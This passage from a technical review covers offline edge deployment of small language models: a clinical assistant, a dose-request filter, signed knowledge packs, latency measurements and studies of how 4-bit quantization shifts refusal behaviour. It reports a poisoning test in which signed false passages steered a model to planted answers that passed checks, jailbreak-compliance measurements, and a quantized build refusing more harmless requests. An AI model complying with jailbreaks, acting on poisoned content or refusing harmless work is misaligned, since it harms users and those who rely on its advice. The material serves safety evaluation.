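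Aletheia did much worse at recommending medical tests, scoring 0.20. The researchers attribute this partly to strict scoring, which marked some clinically acceptable answers as wrong, but they also call this stage the weakest part of the system. The probabilities that the model attached to its diagnoses were also unreliable. They differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 27 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.275), and the error was largest for critical conditions. The interface therefore emphasises the ranking and a severity label rather than the probability.

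The team was strictest about doses. A fine-tuned model of this size will usually answer a question about how much of an antibiotic to give a 3 kg newborn, and the researchers consider a wrong answer the most harmful output Aletheia could produce. A separate program, in effect a text-only monitor, checks the clinician's words before the model starts. It refuses when it finds both a request and a hazard, such as "what dose" together with the name of a drug. Because it requires both, it lets through ordinary history, such as a note that the patient has already had 500 mg of an antibiotic. It handled all 21 test inputs correctly, refusing 9 and passing 12.

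Walusimbi and colleagues argue that such a limit belongs in code because code gives the same result every time and still works if somebody replaces the model, whereas a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. This argument is a good one when nobody on site can correct the model's weights. But the program they describe reads only the clinician's text, so it would not catch a dose that the model included without being asked among its management options. The 21 inputs also cover few of the ways a tired clinician might phrase a request.

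### Errors that stay in the clinic

Suppose Aletheia ranks a milder condition above eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, twice a year in each of 30 clinics. Staff at each clinic would see only two odd answers a year. Someone who saw all 60 would recognise a pattern, but nobody outside a clinic learns of its errors unless someone collects the records or a clinician reports them.

The records would also be incomplete. At the end of a stage, the clinician can save the answer, correct and save it, or leave without saving. A bad answer therefore goes unrecorded if the clinician notices it and closes the window. A clinician who misses the problem may save the answer as it is, and Aletheia may later offer it again for a patient with matching symptoms, labelled with its date and origin.

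Saved cases contain no patient identifiers, so they reveal little if someone steals the laptop. Without identifiers, however, a reviewer cannot look up what was actually wrong with the patient. The corrected cases show where the clinician disagreed with the model, but not where both were mistaken.

*Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant whose developers still have to determine how it will receive new knowledge and whether users understand its advice to refer a patient to more specialised care. Clinical supervision and user testing are also still to come.

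### A fuller log, and knowledge that can change

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) show that a device can keep a fuller log without a network. They ran Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with the software cut off from any connection. For each question, their system searched 950 passages, put the three best matches into the prompt and told the model to answer only from those. The median answer took 22 seconds with the model that has 3 billion weights and 50 seconds with the one that has 7 billion.

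Such a system can log the version of the collection, how closely each passage matched the question, the answer, and the result of every check. A reviewer can then see which evidence the model had and why the system answered or declined. The reviewer cannot use the log to explain an answer that came from the model's weights instead of the passages.

The collection also makes it possible to change the information a fixed model uses. If the maintenance handheld worked like this and its manual lacked the capacitor warning, the maker could send a corrected manual on a memory stick without changing the weights. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call such an update a knowledge pack and protect it with a cryptographic signature. Their device took about 4.5 milliseconds to verify a pack but almost 29 minutes to convert the passages into searchable vectors, so it makes sense for the publisher to convert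 them on another machine.

Checking only the signature and the file hashes let through six of nine bad updates, including an outdated pack and an expired one. A stricter check that also covered version numbers, expiry dates, withdrawn keys and compatibility stopped all nine. During review, the researchers found and corrected a flaw in their first version of this check that let through a pack signed with a withdrawn key.

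Neither check could detect false content from an authorised publisher. The researchers planted false passages about 30 questions that the 3-billion-weight model had previously answered correctly, and signed the pack properly. The model answered none of the 30 correctly and gave the planted answer to 14. Thirteen of those 14 answers passed the later checks, which tested whether the passages matched the question and supported the answer. If a publisher put a wrong step into the handheld's manual, the result would probably be the same, because the manual would support that step.

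The study's monitors worked well on one kind of unanswerable question and poorly on another. The main monitor withheld an answer when even the best passage was too unlike the question. It separated answerable questions from questions about articles missing from the collection with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC was only 0.68 for questions where the collection covered the topic but the relevant passage did not contain the answer. This second kind would be more dangerous on the handheld. If a technician asked how long a newer capacitor stays charged and the manual described only the older one, the passages would still look highly relevant.

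A much simpler monitor rejected answers that contained a citation and no text. Over 300 questions, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, gave 27 correct answers, 23 wrong ones and 90 empty ones, and declined the rest. The monitor reduced the share of answers that were wrong or empty from 81% (113 of 140, counting empty answers as answers) to 46% (23 of 50). This helps users who would otherwise get an empty answer, but the monitor still lets through all 23 wrong answers.

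All these figures come from one device, one family of models and questions about Wikipedia articles. Questions about a maintenance manual, which has near-identical procedures for different cabinets, could give quite different results.

### What the builders did not compare

These projects show that a small language model can produce usable advice on a flight computer with no accelerator, and that an offline tool on an ordinary laptop can guide a clinician through a consultation. Building the systems also exposed problems that a design on paper could easily have missed, such as the orbital timing, the slow thread setting and the withdrawn key.

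The two reports provide little evidence about whether a language model was the right choice. ASTREA's prompt already specified which range of α to choose for short, medium and long episodes. A few lines of ordinary code could apply those rules almost instantly, avoiding the eight-minute delay. Mousist did not test this alternative, so the orbital improvement may owe more to the rules and the 90-minute window than to the language model. Walusimbi and colleagues compared Aletheia only with the unmodified Qwen2.5 model. They plan comparisons with other medical models of similar size, but a comparison with a printed treatment guideline would also be useful, since a clinic without a network can already use one.

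These reports do not provide an error rate that a safety case could use. The interval for the accuracy of Aletheia's first-choice diagnosis runs from 49% to 94%, so the tool could be wrong about half the time or only one time in seventeen. The ten test cases also do not show how many of the wrong answers would have hurt somebody. Two of the co-authors, both practising clinicians, informally tried Aletheia on cases from their own work and found most of its rankings plausible. Two other authors run the company that intends to sell it. People outside the development team will conduct the next study, which is planned to cover at least 500 patient cases in several hospitals and health centres.

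## Measurements of response time on edge hardware

Unlike ASTREA's controller, a technician in front of an open cabinet cannot wait eight minutes for advice. The maintenance handheld's response time depends mostly on how fast its processor calculates and how fast its memory supplies the model's weights.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt, which on the handheld contains the technician's question, the maker's instructions and perhaps some passages from the manual. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the processor can fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to every token. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, so the processor has to fetch all the weights again for every token, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues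 (2026) explain in *LLM Inference at the Edge* that prefill is therefore limited by computing speed and decode by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver.

Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, timed both phases on the Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. They model the prefill time for a prompt of I tokens as aI² + bI + c seconds. The squared term arises because the computation for each token uses all the earlier tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, their fitted values (a = 6.65 × 10⁻⁷, b = 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, c = 0.104) give about 0.43 seconds for a prompt of 512 tokens, which is most of a page. Decode took about 0.10 seconds per token, so processing that prompt takes about as long as generating four or five tokens. *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices* (2026) rejects any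 single fixed estimate of response time because the two phases behave so differently.

### An upper bound on speed

If the memory delivers B bytes per second and the model reads W bytes of weights for each token, then:

tokens per second ≤ B / W

The handheld's model has 3 billion weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each, so W is 1.5 GB. If the handheld's memory delivers 60 GB per second, the model can write at most 60 / 1.5 = 40 tokens per second, and a 30-token answer takes at least 0.75 seconds. The 16-bit original would need at least 3 seconds on the same memory, so quantization also makes the model faster.

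Real devices run slower than the bound allows, sometimes much slower. The AGX Orin's memory delivers 204.8 GB per second. Assuming that Kubwimana and Huang used 16-bit weights, their 8-billion-weight model should need at least 0.078 seconds per token, and they measured 0.10. Their three models reached roughly 60% to 80% of the bound. *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap on a smaller board, the Jetson Orin Nano Super. Its memory delivers 102 GB per second, which would allow about 136 tokens per second for a model with 1.5 billion 4-bit language weights, but the model wrote only 25. The board's normal power management controlled the clock speeds, which may explain part of the gap, and unpacking 4-bit weights also takes time. The handheld would write 30 tokens in about a second at 60% to 80% of its bound, but would need about four seconds at the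 smaller board's efficiency.

The bound leaves out prefill, speech recognition, the monitor, and any slowdown from heat or from other programs using the memory. It also leaves out the stored results for earlier tokens, which the model must read along with the weights. Reading them seems to add little time at moderate input lengths, since the time per token rose by only 3.1% in Kubwimana and Huang's 8-billion-weight model as the input grew from 1 to about 4,000 tokens.

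Speculative decoding can get around the bound. A small helper network proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can produce more than one token. NVIDIA's *Accelerating LLM and VLM Inference for Automotive and Robotics* (2026) promotes it for vehicles and robots, and lists "minimal and predictable latency" among their requirements. Speculative decoding does more to reduce latency than to make it predictable, because the speed depends on how many of the helper's guesses are right.

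### Speed, power and heat on real devices

Liao and colleagues ran Qwen2-VL 2B, which accepts text and images, on the Orin Nano Super and a Raspberry Pi 5, each with and without its accelerator. The Pi's accelerator was a Hailo-10H neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for neural network arithmetic. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a text model on the same NPU and on two phones. *Cloud to Edge* includes Llama 3.2 3B, the closest in size to the handheld's model. All the models in the table have 4-bit weights.

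| Model | Device | Tokens per second | Power | Sustained use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | Raspberry Pi 5, processor only | 5.9 | 9.2 W | Overheated after 14–17 minutes and lost 24% of its speed | Liao and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 16.3 | 6.6 W | No slowdown in 30 minutes | Liao and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | Orin Nano Super, processor only | 16.1 | 13.0 W | Settled at 60–62°C | Liao and colleagues |
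| Qwen2-VL 2B | Orin Nano Super, graphics chip | 24.9 | 13.5 W | Settled at 62–64°C | Liao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 at its peak | Not available | 23.7 tokens per second when hot | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 at its peak | About 1.6 W, display off | 10.4 tokens per second after several answers | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 1.9 W | No slowdown in 20 answers | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
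| Llama 3.2 3B | Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 1.0 | About 6 W | Not measured | *Cloud to Edge* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Orin Nano Super, graphics chip | 6.3 | 12–13 W | Not measured | *Cloud to Edge* |

The last row is the most relevant to the handheld. Its speed includes the wait for the first token, which was about 3 seconds. (The paper labels the first-token waits in milliseconds, but the values fit the measured speeds only if they are in seconds.) At that speed, a 30-token answer would take about 7 seconds, far longer than the bandwidth bound of under half a second for the same board.

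Heat affects the phones most. The iPhone had lost more than a third of its peak speed by the third answer. The Galaxy lost less, but only because the researchers had switched off the display and made it process the prompt in small pieces. These settings kept the phone cool enough to finish the test, but with them it took 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt, a delay that a manufacturer would miss by looking only at tokens per second. The researchers attribute the delay to the software settings, not the chip.

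Results for the same hardware also differ. On the Raspberry Pi 5's processor, *Cloud to Edge* measured 0.3 tokens per second for a model with 1.5 billion weights, whereas Liao and colleagues measured 8.1. *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (2025) reports 5 to 15 for models of about this size. For the Hailo-10H, the figures range from about 1.5 to 22. Liao and colleagues found the NPU nearly three times as fast as the Pi's processor, while an earlier benchmark that they cite, by Le and Durmaz Incel, found it slower. Liao and colleagues think the software around the chip strongly affects the result, so they treat each measurement as a property of the whole combination of hardware and software. The handheld's maker should therefore time the build it ships.

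The Hailo-10H's low power figure also looks doubtful. The 1.9 W average is supposed to cover the whole Raspberry Pi, but the same paper lists about 3.5 W for that system when idle, and Liao and colleagues measured at least 4 W. The sensor probably missed part of the supply.

### Why the slowest answers matter

A device can be fast on average and still respond late often enough to hurt someone, so safety depends on tail latency, the response time exceeded only rarely. Tail latency is usually measured as the 99th percentile, which one run in a hundred exceeds.

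*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) shows how far average and tail response times can diverge. Swami ran MobileNetV2, an image classifier rather than a language model, separately on the GPU and the CPU of an Orin Nano Super, with a deadline of 100 milliseconds per image. Meanwhile, other programs kept the CPU busy, filled half the memory, wrote to disk and used four Bluetooth connections. Each condition had ten trials of 500 classifications.

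| Condition | Path | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other load | Graphics chip | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| No other load | Main processor | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor 25% busy | Main processor | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| All loads combined | Graphics chip | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| All loads combined | Main processor | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The load changed fewer than 1% of the predictions on either path, so both would have passed an accuracy test, although Swami did not measure how many predictions were correct. Under the combined load, the main processor's mean response time exceeded the deadline, and about a quarter of its results were late. The lighter load better shows why the slowest responses should be measured as well as the mean. With the processor 25% busy, the mean was a third of the deadline, but at least 1% of results were late, which is six or more per minute at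 ten images per second.

The two paths also used different runtimes and numerical precision, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the graphics chip. Swami's later article, *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (2026), calls separation from the competing programs the dominant factor. The two paths differed by only 4 milliseconds until other programs started, which supports his claim.

Liao and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model on the same type of board. They used identical weights and the same release of llama.cpp on the main processor and the graphics chip, so runtime and precision did not differ. When other programs saturated the main processor, decoding slowed by 41.5% on that processor and by 8.3% on the graphics chip. On the Raspberry Pi, decoding slowed by 45.4% on the processor and by 12.3% with the NPU. The test used three prompts with three trials each and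 reported averages, so it cannot show how late the slowest answers would be.

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) reports a median response time of 67 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 187 milliseconds for a language-model system. The system achieves these times by restricting the model's first token to a list of fault categories and acting on that token. These figures exclude the full explanation, which arrives later.

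Most of the other benchmarks have too few runs to describe a tail. *Cloud to Edge* averages five runs, and *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026) relies on one. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran 20, but they used the same prompt each time and no randomness, so the model wrote the same number of tokens in every run on the NPU. Technicians ask different questions and get answers of different lengths, so a language model's response time would vary even on an otherwise idle device. Competing programs could explain nearly all of the variation Swami measured, because an image classifier does the same arithmetic for every picture.

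*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for vehicle computers, uses the 99.9th percentile of response time for safety-critical tasks, but only the 90th for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which it describes as "not a safety-critical task". One answer in ten could therefore be very late without affecting that model's result. Measuring a higher percentile requires a longer test. At 5 seconds per answer, 10,000 answers take about 14 hours, and only ten of them would lie beyond the 99.9th percentile.

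A language model can also delay other programs that share its memory, such as one that processes a vehicle's camera images. Mei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EdgePace*, ran Qwen2.5 1.5B on an Orin Nano Super beside a program that had 33 milliseconds to process each set of images from four cameras. The program missed 18.3% of its deadlines. They then built a scheduler that can pause the language model within a layer whenever the camera program is at risk of missing a deadline. The scheduler cut missed deadlines to 7.7% but slowed the language model by 28%. A safety case for such a vehicle would still have to explain why missing 7.7% of camera deadlines is acceptable.

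### Dividing a deadline

Suppose the handheld's maker decides that a spoken reply must begin within 4 seconds of the end of the question. One possible division is:

| Stage | Time allowed | What has to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | 1.0 s | Speech recognition, finding the manual's paragraph, prefill |
| Generation | 2.0 s | The whole answer |
| Monitor | 0.2 s | Scoring the answer |
| Reserve | 0.3 s | Small overruns |
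| Fallback | 0.5 s | Starting to read the manual's paragraph aloud |

If no approved answer is ready 3.5 seconds after the technician stops speaking, the handheld reads the manual's paragraph aloud. This fallback can begin promptly because the device finds the paragraph while processing the input. A monitor that requires extra answers from the model could not finish within 0.2 seconds.

The speed of the generation stage limits how long the answer can be. If the handheld generates 20 tokens per second, half its theoretical maximum, it can produce 40 tokens in 2 seconds. If heat then slows it by 24%, as happened to the Raspberry Pi, it generates only 15.2 tokens per second, or about 30 in the same time. The maker should therefore set the limit at 30 tokens.

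Without a limit, the generation stage could overrun by any amount. In Kubwimana and Huang's tests, Llama 3.1 8B took an average of 2.5 seconds per question. A version trained to write out its reasoning before answering took 143 seconds and scored 3.4 percentage points higher. *TimelyLLM* (2024), a scheduling system for robots, generates text in segments of limited length and estimates the worst-case time by dividing the number of remaining tokens by the recent generation speed. The estimate will be too low if the device then slows down.

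Mei and colleagues divide their deadlines in a similar way while the model is running. Their scheduler starts with the time left before the answer becomes useless, then subtracts the expected time to finish the answer and a reserve for parsing and delivering it. When no time is left over, it stops pausing the model. They also limited answers to 16 tokens, and every measured answer arrived in time.

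A short output limit can make answers worse. Liao and colleagues used the Orin Nano Super's graphics chip to test 25 questions under different limits. Accuracy was 32% with at most 32 tokens, 52% with 64 and 64% with 256, but they ran each question only once per setting. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) found that the effect on mathematical problems varied with the model's size and design and with the prompt. The maker should therefore test models under the limit before choosing one.

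On the handheld, a limit could create the hazard that the monitor is supposed to catch, by cutting off a capacitor warning that the model puts at the end of its answer. The maker can instruct the model to put the warning first, but the model may not follow that instruction. The runtime can report whether the model finished or reached the limit, which is a more reliable check. The handheld should treat any answer that reached the limit as an alarm and use the fallback. Starting to speak while the model is still writing would shorten the wait, but the technician could act on the first part of the answer before the monitor had checked the rest.

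### An observed maximum is not a worst case

Even a long test shows only the slowest response under the conditions its designers chose. On the Hailo-10H, Tummalapalli and colleagues recorded a slowest prefill of 1.29 seconds in 19 runs. They excluded the first run, which took 11.86 seconds and included loading the model. If the handheld restarted during a job, the technician would also have to wait for the model to load.

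For simpler real-time software, engineers can sometimes calculate a worst-case execution time from the paths through the program and the known timing of the processor. On the boards in these tests, clock speeds change with temperature and several programs compete for memory, which makes this calculation very difficult. Mei and colleagues plan pauses using the longest observed time for each piece of the computation, and they state that these values "are not worst-case execution-time bounds".

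The maker may not need such a bound for the model. If the timer always fires at 3.5 seconds and the fallback always starts within half a second, the reply begins on time however slow the model is. The guarantee depends on a few hundred lines of ordinary code, which engineers can analyse much more easily than the model. But that code also needs a processor that is free when the timer fires. Swami's classifier, also ordinary software, became almost nine times slower at the 99th percentile when it shared its processor cores. The timer and the fallback should therefore have their own core or small chip.

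## Experiments comparing the compressed model with the original

The handheld can meet its deadline partly because its model stores each weight in only 4 bits. But developers usually test a model's safety at 16 bits, and somebody else often makes the 4-bit copy. Three studies from 2026 ran the same safety tests on both versions. Most of these tests measure refusal by giving the model harmful requests and counting how many it declines. Refusal is a small part of the handheld's safety, but researchers have compared more builds on refusal than on any other part.

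### Good quality scores and fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests the common shortcut of checking the quality of a compressed model's text and assuming that the model is still as safe as the original. The study covers 45 compressed builds of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Thirty-four are GGUF files at various bit widths. The other 11 have 4-bit weights and were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. AWQ rescales the weights that most affect the model's internal signals, so that rounding harms them less. GPTQ compensates for each rounding error by adjusting the weights not yet rounded.

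Kadadekar called a build a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, seven of them AWQ or GPTQ, and a tenth came close. The table shows some of the nine. Quality is measured by BERTScore, which compares an answer's wording with a reference text.

| Model | Compression | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
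|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K (about 2 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Kadadekar gives no confidence intervals for these drops. The refusal figures are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per build, and a drop of 12 points would then be about two and a half standard errors. Among 45 builds, chance might explain one of the smaller drops, but it could not explain losses of 20 points or more. Kadadekar measured refusals with a program that searches for set phrases and with a language model as judge, and the two results differed by 65 points for one build. The drops in the table probably come from the phrase search, because two of them exceed the largest change the judge found for the same compression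 method (56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ). A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers and did not change the category of any of the ten builds, but no human checked the labels.

The study also compared three quality measures with a range of safety measures, making 36 pairings. In every pairing, quality and safety moved in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others. This is limited evidence, because with only six models, chance would produce such a split about 97% of the time in any one pairing even if quality and safety were unrelated. It still counts against the shortcut, which works only if quality and safety reliably move together.

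Measurements inside the models did not reveal the loss of refusals either. Earlier research had linked refusal to one direction in a model's hidden states, but this direction stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had largely stopped refusing. Kadadekar had more success with a score based on how the wording of refusals changed. The score flagged all ten builds for further testing and cleared 23 others, but Kadadekar had tuned it on these same builds.

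The handheld would more likely use Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. Across six models, this format changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, as scored by the first judge. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six builds after further safety checks, so using Q4_K_M does not guarantee a safe build.

### Two small models that changed in opposite directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three chat models with 3 or 4 billion weights, about the size of the handheld's model. Kaya recorded the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the data, though in a private repository rather than a public registry. The original and compressed versions of each model received the same prompts and always generated the most probable token. A larger language model then judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

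The experiments used two settings. In the forced start, the model had to continue a reply to each of 562 harmful requests, given the first few words of a compliant answer. In the free start, the model wrote its whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to keep a model from refusing it.

| Model | Likelihood lost at 4 bits (nats per token) | Change in harmful replies, forced start (points) | Change in compliance, free start (points) |
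|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.144 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.038 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.138 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The likelihood column shows how much less probable the original model's harmless replies became under the compressed model. Losses are in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. A loss of 0.038 nats means that each token became about 4% less probable on average, and 0.144 means about 13%.

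Two of the changes in behaviour are statistically significant. In the forced start, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2.5 3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2% (95% interval for the increase, 2.8 to 9.8 points). In the free start, Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% (interval for the decrease, 6.2 to 14.0 points). Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts changed the most.

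The Llama build had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points, from 9.5%, on harmless requests that Kaya took from a set worded like jailbreaks. The rate hardly changed on plainly worded harmless requests.

The size of the Qwen increase is uncertain. Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand, which gave an estimate of 19.4 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The automated judge had missed many replies that were just beginning to comply when the 128-token limit cut them off. Kaya was the only human labeller, and the judge was a 4-bit model.

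Kaya also tested 8-bit builds, whose likelihood almost matched the original's. The judge's verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of the forced-start prompts, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate stayed about the same. To show that compression made a model less safe, a tester therefore has to count changes in both directions, not just find a few harmful requests that only the 4-bit build answers. Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits refused 54 jailbreak prompts that the original had complied with, and complied with 13 that the original had refused.

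### Why the direction varies

Rounding changes each weight slightly. If the nearest available value to a weight of 0.37 is 0.40, the error is +0.03. Kaya asked whether any disturbance of this size would move a model in the same direction, or whether the exact pattern of errors mattered.

Kaya made altered copies of the original Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B models, with errors as large as those caused by compression. In one copy of each model, Kaya reversed the sign of every compression error. In three more copies of each, Kaya shuffled the errors within small groups of weights, and in another three, Kaya replaced them with random noise.

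The shuffled and random copies shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, and their average effects were close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). Reversing the signs reversed the estimated effects, to −3.0 and +3.7 points, although neither is significant by itself. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. With errors at half their real size, the Llama model lost only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for a routine quality check to detect, but it complied 5.8 points less often.

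Whether a build refuses more or less often therefore depends on which way its particular rounding errors push the choice between refusing and complying. A model largely makes this choice in the first few tokens of its reply, and when the two options are almost tied, a small push is enough to change it. Kaya could not identify the mechanism inside the model. The real errors shifted the hidden states along the direction linked to refusal, but so did errors in builds whose behaviour stayed the same.

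This helps explain why published results conflict. Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B refused far less often than the original, while Kaya's AWQ build of the same model showed no significant change. The two studies used different prompts and probably made their builds with different software, and the description "4-bit AWQ" is too loose to predict how a build will behave. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model Kaya tried it on, which agrees with the small changes Kadadekar found.

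### Harmful medical requests

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compares five models with 7 or 8 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using GPTQ for all the compressed builds. One test used 450 harmful medical requests and a keyword search to detect refusals. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate fell from 0.373 to 0.307, or from about 168 requests to 138. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose by 5.6% of its original value, but the researchers suspect the keyword search may have produced this increase.

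The paper gives no intervals for the refusal rates. Treating the two Qwen results as separate samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 13 percentage points for the drop, so the drop is probably real but could be very small. The choice of model mattered more than compression, since refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models.

The drop would not have shown up in exam scores, because Qwen2.5 7B lost very little accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions. However, a problem with the answer format may have affected this comparison. On one exam with four options per question, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.8% correctly at 16 bits, below the 25% expected from guessing.

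The study's 19 conversations about possible emergencies are closer to the clinic tablet's own hazards. On these, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 0.289 to 0.212 at 4 bits, while its score over all 150 conversations hardly changed. Because each model graded its own answers and 19 cases are very few, Twagirayezu and Mitra present the result as a reason for a larger study.

They also found that the sample text GPTQ uses can greatly affect accuracy. When they replaced 128 samples of Wikipedia text with 128 medical exam questions, the accuracy of the 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B on that exam fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, about the level of guessing. The model, method and number of bits were the same in both builds.

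Eight-bit weights look safer in these studies. The multiple-choice scores fell by at most 1.9% of their original value, and none of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. But 8-bit weights would double the size of the handheld's model to 3 GB and halve its maximum speed to 20 tokens per second. At half that maximum, it could write only 20 tokens in the two seconds available for generation, which leaves little room for an instruction and a warning.

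### Which test results a maker can reuse

The maker of the handheld can reuse the supplier's questions and marking rules, and use the 16-bit model's scores as a baseline. Those scores cannot replace results from the 4-bit build, because the size and direction of the difference are unknown until someone measures it.

Results for individual answers transfer even less well than overall rates. In Kaya's forced-start test, between 65% and 93% of the replies from the 8-bit builds differed in wording from the original's. Suppose the 16-bit model makes 20 errors on 1,000 maintenance questions and the 4-bit build also makes 20. Some of the 4-bit build's errors may be on questions that the original answered correctly. If the maker had added a fixed warning for each of the original's 20 errors, the new errors would have no warning.

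Kaya's paired design is a reasonable template for the comparison. Both builds answer the same questions, the tester counts changes in each direction, and an 8-bit build shows how much the answers vary when compression has little overall effect. Kaya treated two builds as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lay within 5 percentage points either way. That margin may be acceptable for refusals of jailbreak prompts, but five more dangerous instructions in every 100 answers would be much worse.

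### Measuring the difference in token choice

A maker could also try to keep the compressed model close to the original from the start. Deng and colleagues set out five requirements for preparing a spacecraft's language model:

- The model must fit into the memory set aside for it, in a file format that the spacecraft's runtime can execute.
- It must be a single static file under version control.
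- Its behaviour must stay close to that of the 16-bit model that engineers validated on the ground.
- The preparation must work with few or no labelled examples from the mission.
- The computing work must happen on the ground, once per release, at a predictable cost.

To measure closeness, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives token i the probability pᵢ and the compressed model gives it qᵢ, the divergence at that position in a text is:

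D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model gives "isolate", "remove" and "check" probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, and the compressed model gives them 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. Then D = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.36) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.04), which is about 0.023. K is the average of D over all positions in a sample of text.

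Their program, QSelect, tries to make K small by combining several compression methods in one model:

1. Engineers compress the whole model separately with AWQ, GPTQ and a third method, AutoRound. All three versions use the same number of bits and the same storage format.
2. QSelect starts with the AutoRound version and takes its first weight matrix.
3. It inserts each method's version of that matrix in turn, runs the whole model on the sample text and calculates K.
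4. It keeps the version with the lowest K, provided that K is lower than before. Otherwise it leaves the matrix as it was.
5. It moves to the next matrix and repeats the comparison until it has covered them all, then saves the result as one fixed model.

Llama 3.2 3B has 196 such matrices, and the selection took about 84 minutes on one data-centre GPU. At 4 bits, K on new text was 0.088, compared with 0.111 for the best single method. The 4-bit model's accuracy on a set of general benchmarks was 48.5%, compared with 51.0% for the original and 39.0% for a 3-bit version made the same way.

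Deng and colleagues also give QSelect the option of using labelled examples to favour correct answers. If a change raises both accuracy and K, the model has moved away from the behaviour that engineers validated, so the acceptance tests have to cover the difference.

K also limits how often the two models would choose different tokens. At one position, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. In the example it is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 2 = 0.10. If both models draw their tokens at random, and one pairs the draws so that they agree as often as possible, the models still differ 10% of the time. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most √(D/2). Because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, it follows that:

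mean difference in token choice ≤ √(K/2)

If K were 0.02, the models would differ on at most √(0.02/2) = 10% of tokens on average. QSelect's measured K of 0.088 gives a limit of about 21%, which is only modestly better than the limit of about 24% for the best single method, whose K is 0.111.

The bound applies to reference text, where both models see the same preceding words at every position. In real use, each model continues from its own output. If the compressed model begins with "remove" instead of "isolate", the two answers diverge from there, and K no longer limits the difference.

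The bound also doesn't cover a device that always picks the most probable token. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the compressed model reverses them. The distance is only 0.02, but the two models choose differently every time. An average can also hide a large difference at the few positions that matter most, such as the first word of a refusal. With Kaya's half-sized errors, a tiny loss of likelihood accompanied a clear change in behaviour. Kaya measured lost likelihood instead of K, but both measures compare the models on fixed text, so a small K could also accompany such a change.

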